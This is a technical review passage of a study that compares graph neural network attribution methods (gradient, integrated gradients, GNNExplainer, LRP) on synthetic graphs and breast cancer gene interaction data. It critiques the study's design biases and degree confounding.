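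The first experiments used artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes. The signal was planted in one node (the needle), a hub and its neighbours, a connected pathway, or a cascade of rising values. A three-layer network classified every test graph correctly in all four tasks. The needle column shows how often the right node ranked first, and the other columns show the fraction of the total absolute score assigned to the right nodes.

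| Method | Needle | Hub | Pathway | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.0 | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| LRP-$\varepsilon$ | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Integrated gradients and LRP agree almost perfectly, but neither independently confirms the other. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients with a zero reference and LRP with a small $\varepsilon$ both reduce to gradient × input. The biases in these networks evidently had little effect on the agreement.

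The design also favours those two methods. In the hub task, the neighbours have values near $\pm2$, while the background nodes' values average about 0.24 in magnitude. Even if every node had the same gradient, multiplying by the input would give the neighbours about eight times the score of the background nodes. Higgins and colleagues conclude that the two methods are better at recovering distributed signals, but some of that advantage comes from the data rather than from what the network learnt.

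A separate comparison of LRP rules agrees with the earlier evidence against $z^+$. On the hub, pathway and cascade tasks, the $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ rules always ranked a true node first, while the $z^+$ and $\alpha\beta$ rules did so about 60% to 64% of the time.

#### Breast cancer genes

The real data were gene-activity measurements from 1,222 breast cancer samples, placed on a database of protein interactions. The classifier had a balanced accuracy of 89.7%. Higgins and colleagues gave every gene a hub score, which is high when the attribution is concentrated one or two links away and fades further out. The table shows the percentile ranks of three known cancer genes among all genes.

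| Gene | Integrated gradients | Gradient | LRP-$\varepsilon$ | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 99.3 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 21.6 |
| BRCA1 | 91.8 | 72.6 | 50.1 | 18.6 |
| ESR1 | 99.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 | 29.7 |

The methods agreed much less than on the small graphs. Integrated gradients concentrated its scores on the direct neighbours of the cancer genes, while GNNExplainer's scores rose with distance. The gradient spread its scores more evenly and sometimes scored the cancer gene itself highly. The top 100 genes also suggested different biological processes: protein synthesis for integrated gradients, nerve signalling for gradients and metabolism for LRP.

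Higgins and colleagues interpret the peak around the cancer genes as a sign that disease signals are distributed over neighbourhoods. The peak may instead have arisen because the genes' own input values were zero. Integrated gradients and LRP both multiply by the input, which would explain why integrated gradients gave a score of 0 to all four cancer genes studied (BRCA1, ESR1, MYC and TP53) and LRP gave 0 to BRCA1, even though the plain gradient for ESR1 and TP53 was clearly not zero.

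A gene's number of links also affected its hub score, explaining 19.6% of the variance for integrated gradients, 8.5% for GNNExplainer and less than 0.1% for the other two methods. Higgins and colleagues combined the methods into a consensus score, which reduced the figure to 2.3%. But the consensus still ranked well-connected genes highly. Its rank correlation with the number of links was 0.69, or 0.79 after tuning the weights of the methods, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients alone. The tuned version placed all four cancer genes in the top 1%, but this is to be expected if those genes also guided the tuning.

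All of these comparisons measure whether an explanation identifies genes that biologists already consider important. The classifier may rely on other genes, in which case a faithful method should rank the well-known ones low. Deleting a gene's links and running the classifier again would test the explanations more directly, although the altered graph may be unlike those the classifier was trained on, and the result may depend on how the links are removed.
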